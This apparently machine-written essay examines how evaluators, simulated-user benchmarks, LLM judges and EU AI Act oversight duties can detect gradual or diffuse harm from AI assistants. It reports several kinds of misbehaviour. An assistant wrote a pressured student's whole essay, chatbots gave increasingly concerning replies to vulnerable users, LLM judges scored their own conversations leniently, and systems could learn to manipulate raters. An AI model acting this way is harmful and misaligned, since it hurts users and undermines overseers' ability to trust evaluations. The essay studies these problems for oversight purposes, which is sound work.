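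Group figures give evaluators a comparison, and the experiments on company pay suggest that people notice a skew more easily when the data are in one table than when they are split into ten pieces. An average can still hide harm if an assistant helps some people and hurts others. Suppose it raises half of students' scores by 5 points and lowers the other half's by 5, regardless of how good the students were to begin with. The average stays the same, but a standard deviation of 10 points would rise to about 11.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in spread, an analyst would need to compare about 630 students who used the assistant with about 630 who didn't. She would then know that the assistant affected students differently, but not which ones it had hurt.

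Only a randomised trial can show with much confidence that the assistant caused a difference. Researchers can't ethically assign people to something they expect to be harmful, but they can ask existing users to stop, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks. They can also randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant when they don't yet know which is better.

Both designs assume that one person's use doesn't affect people in the other group. Suppose teachers set less writing once most students in a school use an assistant. Students who have given up the assistant then write less too, and a trial that compares them with their classmates will underestimate the harm. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole schools, but they would need many more students. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 780 students if researchers assign them individually. If they assign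 schools instead, with 30 students from each and a tenth of the variation in scores between schools, they would need about 3,060 students in 102 schools. For a change that reaches a whole country at once, such as a fall in trust in published information, there may be no unaffected group to compare.

### Simulated users

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a trade-off between real chat logs and controlled studies. Chat logs capture what people do but can't easily establish causes. Controlled studies can, but they cost more and are artificial. Simulating users is a cheaper way to control the conditions, and it lets researchers examine dangerous conversations without putting a vulnerable person in one.

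Weilnhammer and colleagues' SIM-VAIL framework simulates 30 users by combining each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky act or coming to depend on the chatbot. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations. A conversation lasted at most ten turns and ended early if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed.

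On average, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some went wrong early, and some went wrong and recovered. The chatbots gave less concerning replies to simulated users who had the same aims but no mental illness. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of about 500 conversations with a calmer one, and the chatbots' later replies remained less concerning for at least five more turns. An evaluator who catches one bad reply early may therefore prevent others, which is another reason to think that judging single replies can be useful.

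ImpactBench, by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, covers a wider range of effects. It turns material from 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no questions about an assistant's behaviour. The researchers tested ten models on each question in three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult user. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, planning each message before writing it and making certain moves at set turns, such as stressing a deadline. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the finished conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred, without access to the simulated user's instructions.

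Assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for them and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. For learning and skill development, the figures were only 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student short of time asked for a thesis and an outline, kept pressing, and received an entire essay "ready to paste in". The assistant later refused to invent citations, so a check for academic dishonesty might have counted the conversation as a success. These rates don't show how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users put them under heavy pressure. Experts who reviewed a sample rated the pressure significant or extreme in 71% of cases.

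### Who checked the automated judges

Both studies depend on a language model's verdicts, so both asked people to check them.

| | SIM-VAIL | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | 27 doctors | 19 experts in psychology, communication and related fields |
| What they read | One message and the reply to it | Whole conversations of up to six turns |
| Agreement with one another | Correlation of 0.41 | Alpha of 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the question |
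| Agreement with the judge | Correlation of 0.49 | 83.3% of verdicts, kappa of 0.667 |

In the SIM-VAIL check, the judge's ratings correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, slightly above the 0.41 between two doctors. Doctors disagree enough that even the average rating of a huge panel would correlate with one doctor's ratings at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. Dividing 0.49 by 0.64 suggests that the judge would correlate with such a panel at about 0.77, so its ratings seem to reflect much of what doctors' ratings have in common.

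But the doctors read single exchanges, and SIM-VAIL's main purpose is to find harm that builds up across a conversation. Only one psychiatrist, Veith Weilnhammer, checked whole conversations, and he had helped design the simulated users. His scores for 270 conversations agreed well with the judge's (ICC of 0.73). Someone who hadn't worked on the framework might have agreed less.

The ImpactBench reviewers read whole conversations and gave 297 ratings, but only 36 conversations, covering four of the 809 questions, had more than one reviewer. The 83.3% agreement rate compares the judge with the majority of reviewers, so it probably means they matched on 30 of those 36 conversations. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 92%. The conversations also came from an earlier set of models.

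The experts agreed least, and hardly at all (alpha of 0.12), on whether the assistant had supported a learner step by step. Some reviewers thought that giving step-by-step instructions was not the same as supporting the learner's own reasoning. This matters because ImpactBench's most worrying results are about learning, and this was the only learning question that several experts reviewed.

The main limitation of simulation is that a simulated student has no skill to lose, and a better judge would not change that. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that their conversations cannot represent slow processes such as dependence, changes in belief or loss of skills. The benchmark can show that an assistant does students' work for them, but finding out whether this leaves them worse at the work requires a study of real students.

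### Audits by users in their own setting

Real users can report things that neither a simulation nor an outside reader would know. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that this matters most for assistants that adapt to each person, because an auditor with a fresh account tests a different assistant from the one a long-term user has. Cha says many audits assume that auditors can specify harms without observing real use, that members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way, and that what counts as harm stays the same over time.

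Two people with the same background may react differently to the same reply, and one person's reaction may change over time. In one of Cha's examples, a user at first enjoys an assistant's suggestions of food from their own culture, but later feels stereotyped by them. An audit done at the start would have recorded only the user's satisfaction.

Cha proposes letting people mark a moment in a conversation as harmful and, if they wish, explain why. Their reports would shape how the assistant treats them afterwards, rather than just being stored for the developer. People could also adopt, reject or amend descriptions written by others with similar experiences, so that they don't have to explain everything themselves. They would not have to take part to be safe.

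Alternatively, the assistant could learn each user's sensitivities by itself. Cha objects that people whose views differ most from the system's defaults would then have to correct it more often, and reveal more about themselves, to get the treatment that others receive from the start. Some of that burden would remain under Cha's own proposal, which also requires users to trust a company with their complaints. Cha acknowledges that companies may ignore such reports and people may misuse them.

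The proposal has not been tried, and it covers only what Cha calls experiential harms, which people can themselves identify and report, so the student would have had nothing to mark. A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret. The user in the food example might have learned to recognise a slight that was always there (greater sensitivity), or might have become quicker to take offence (a lower criterion). If the harm consists in how the user experiences the suggestion, there may be no fact apart from the user's reaction to determine which had happened.

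### Where human judgement returns

All of these remedies still rely on people to choose what to measure, decide how much harm is too much, and check any automated judge. They may therefore reintroduce the original weakness.

A researcher who compares students' unaided essays doesn't have to perceive harm in any one of them, but she does have to suspect that writing might suffer. She can still miss harms that nobody suspects. Routinely recording many outcomes helps, as it did in the adenoma trial that exposed Vioxx's danger to the heart. But a study that tests 40 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm even if the assistant has no effect. The simplest correction would require roughly twice as many participants.

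Deciding how much harm to accept is a different kind of task. Suppose a trial found that an assistant lowered unaided essay scores by three points but led more students to finish the course. People could agree on both results and still disagree about whether to release the assistant, as the three psychiatrists disagreed about what an AI owes its users. Setting the limit on acceptable harm before seeing the results at least stops a company from changing it afterwards to suit a product it wants to sell.

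The weakness returns most fully when people check an automated judge by reading the same transcripts. Reviewers can catch some of the judge's errors this way, and might notice if it favours its own conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models scored their own conversations about 0.9 points less concerning, on the ten-point scale, than other models did. Their main results avoided this problem because no chatbot judged itself. But if the transcript contains no sign of the harm, the judge and the reviewers will both miss it, however well they agree.

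Planting cases with known answers can help with this problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues told a chatbot to write replies with either very low or very high levels of each kind of risk, and the judge almost always ranked the high-risk reply as riskier. However, a chatbot told to be as harmful as possible probably produces obvious examples, and its instructions used the same definitions of risk as the judge.

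A stronger check would compare the judge's verdicts with what happens to people. Researchers could randomly assign students an assistant that passes ImpactBench's questions about learning or one that fails them, then test their unaided writing at the end of term. If the two groups wrote equally well, the questions would not be measuring harm to writing, however closely experts and the judge agreed on the answers. If the students with the failing assistant did worse, a developer could use the questions as a quick warning sign for later versions. Researchers would have to repeat the trial periodically, because a new assistant might discourage practice in ways the old questions don't cover.

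## What the law asks human overseers to notice

Developers may not pay for repeated trials like these unless a law requires them to. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a good test case because it requires human oversight and bans some kinds of influence that people don't notice. Most of its duties apply to providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. The oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, marking exams or assessing asylum claims. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

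A general assistant that a student chooses for homework would probably not be high-risk, since the Act's education category covers uses such as admissions and marking. The student isn't a deployer either, because the Act doesn't count people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. So nobody would have a legal duty to oversee her year with the assistant, although the ban on manipulation could still apply to it.

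### The rules in force in December 2026

The ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025, but the oversight duties have not started. For uses such as hiring, they were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The delay was partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management.

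The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties. Gradual harm can grow in that time even if the design stays the same, for instance as recruiters come to rely on the tool more.

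### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance";
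- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it safely.

These abilities are more useful for catching a system that malfunctions than for catching one that causes gradual or diffuse harm while working normally. The hiring tool that takes 1.2 points off one group's scores doesn't make any single applicant's file look odd. Its shortlisting rates would count as unexpected performance only if somebody had told the overseer what rates to expect for each group.

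Article 14 doesn't require overseers to work case by case, so a deployer could also give them monthly totals. But the powers it lists apply to individual outputs or the running of the system. An overseer who discovered a two-point gap could override some rejections, without knowing which were unjust, or stop the tool. Removing the deduction would normally be the provider's job.

The Act's most demanding oversight rule covers a harm that can be visible in a single case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. The second check adds little if the same resemblances fool both people. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

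### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act prohibits a practice only if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
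4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the second condition broadly. It covers subliminal images that flash by too quickly to register, but also cases where a person is unaware of how an influence works or how it affects their opinions. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. A system might learn to manipulate people because doing so to human raters earns approval in training, which is one way sycophancy could arise. However, the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

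The other conditions are harder to meet. The writing assistant that shifted people's views on standardised testing might well meet the second condition, because its makers had told it to favour one side. But a regulator would also have to show that it substantially influenced a decision, such as a vote, and identify a significant harm. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention societal harm only as something that may accompany these. A voter who changes sides has not obviously suffered any of them.

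The law recognises harm that builds up. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to harms that may be "accumulated over time", in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people. The European Commission's guidelines apply the same idea to manipulation, noting that psychological harm may accumulate and not be immediately apparent. Their example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. Regulators can act before harm occurs if there is a plausible causal link and the harm is reasonably likely. A study that ties an assistant's behaviour to a later effect could therefore support a case before that effect has appeared in most users.

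The guidelines cover diffuse harm less well. They treat the number of people affected as relevant, but also say that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". On that reading, the ban would not cover the news summariser that slightly weakens millions of people's judgement of headlines, however many extra mistakes those people make in total. A manipulative system that slightly raised every user's risk of serious injury might still be banned, because some users would be seriously hurt, even if nobody could tell which injuries the system had caused.

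The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding. Under the guidelines, the bans need to be interpreted narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, also finds "significant harm" ambiguous and points out that the Act has no high-risk class for subliminal systems. A system whose influence falls just short of the ban may therefore face no oversight duty.

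Authorities can open a case themselves or respond to a complaint, but people rarely complain about an influence they haven't noticed. A year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. That could mean companies were complying, the authorities weren't ready, or nobody had detected a violation.

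### What monitoring after sale adds

The duty best suited to detecting gradual and diffuse harm falls on providers. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources. It must let the provider check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives as one reason for this duty that some systems continue to learn after sale.

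Pooling records across customers can make bias detectable much sooner. Suppose a small firm using the biased hiring tool receives 400 applications a year, half from each group. The firm would need 16 years to collect the 3,200 files per group required for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. A provider with 200 such customers could collect them in about a month, if the customers all used the same version and recorded applicants' groups.

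Privacy law has made such records difficult to keep. The Digital Omnibus eases this by letting deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act had allowed only providers to do this. The permission still applies only when such data are strictly necessary, and it does not require anyone to look for bias.

Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance, but it doesn't explicitly require them to follow the people affected or compare those people with others the system never assessed. The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but the duty has little practical force until the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements to be checked apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's guidance on how to plan the monitoring is due by 2 September 2027.

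The table sets out which tasks an overseer could do by reading single cases and which need other information.

| Task | From single cases? | Further data needed | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a wrong output | Yes, if the file shows the error | None | – |
| Notice a gradual decline in accuracy | Only with a running tally | Correct answers over time | The deployer, if anyone |
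| Notice a diffuse skew between groups | Only after thousands of cases | Group totals from many customers | The provider |
| Notice an imperceptible harm | Only if the file contains a known warning sign | Tests of the people affected | Often nobody |
| Show that an assistant manipulates users | Only if a deception is visible | Conversation histories and a comparison group | The provider, for the histories |

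Regulators can obtain some of what providers hold. The Digital Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems, which would include ChatGPT, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can order a company to give it access to such a system and to keep relevant data. These powers would help the office obtain conversation histories, but not data on a comparison group if the company never had one.

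### Whether these duties can work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to an automated process does not by itself improve decisions. It cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were misled too. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were making the decisions when operators rely heavily on its advice.

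Another EDPS example shows why over-reliance is hard to prove. Police in Durham, England, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its advice. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, but officers would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right. Suppose an overseer accepts 95 of 100 recommendations. She may have made no mistakes if 95 of the 100 were correct, but if only 80 were, she accepted at least 15 wrong ones. In the mammogram study, researchers could tell these situations apart because they knew the right answers.

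In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, because for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what the unbiased outcome would have been. An employer, for example, rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Not knowing the right answers also makes it hard to detect a gradual decline in a tool's accuracy. To have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy had dropped from 90% to 85%, an overseer would need to know the right answer in about 680 cases from before the drop and 680 from after.

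Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, although over-reliance depends partly on the deployer, for example on how it organises the work. Deployers must choose competent overseers but don't have to enable this awareness. Awareness may not be enough anyway. Warnings reduced reliance on wrong advice in the tissue experiment but didn't help people using the biased writing assistant. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself as a risk. Most of the standards are still unfinished, so there is time to add references to the research.

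Researchers disagree more about where to place oversight than about whether it can fail. The EDPS concentrates on oversight in real time, when a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. That is the right time to catch a wrong diagnosis, but when harm is gradual, stopping any single output may not help. Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a system designer might track the tool's performance over many patients, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand retraining. This gives someone the job of looking for slow and diffuse harm. It works only if information passes between the layers, and under the Act the radiologist and the designer would often work for different organisations.

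Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This standard is sensible, but somebody has to measure the harm. They warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, and so create an illusion of control. The UK's 2020 exam grades illustrate the danger. According to the EDPS, an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Unlike most people affected by a diffuse harm, these students could compare their results with their teachers' predictions.

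An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, recommended testing human oversight before relying on it. It proposed randomised trials for each high-risk use to show whether people follow a system's good advice and correct its bad advice. If overseers could not prevent a system's biases, the article said, nobody should deploy it in that form. It cited an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not require a trial to show that they can.

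Such trials would need to be large. If a tool alone gets 10% of decisions wrong and oversight lowers this to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 decisions with oversight and 3,200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Planting only obvious errors would not test whether overseers notice gradual ones, so researchers could replay a year of past cases over a few days and add a gradual decline or a skew between groups, much as the heart-sound experiment made its AI steadily worse. They could then test whether overseers do better with a running tally or a table of group totals. This would work for errors in case files, but it could not test whether overseers would notice users losing a skill, because that loss happens outside the files.
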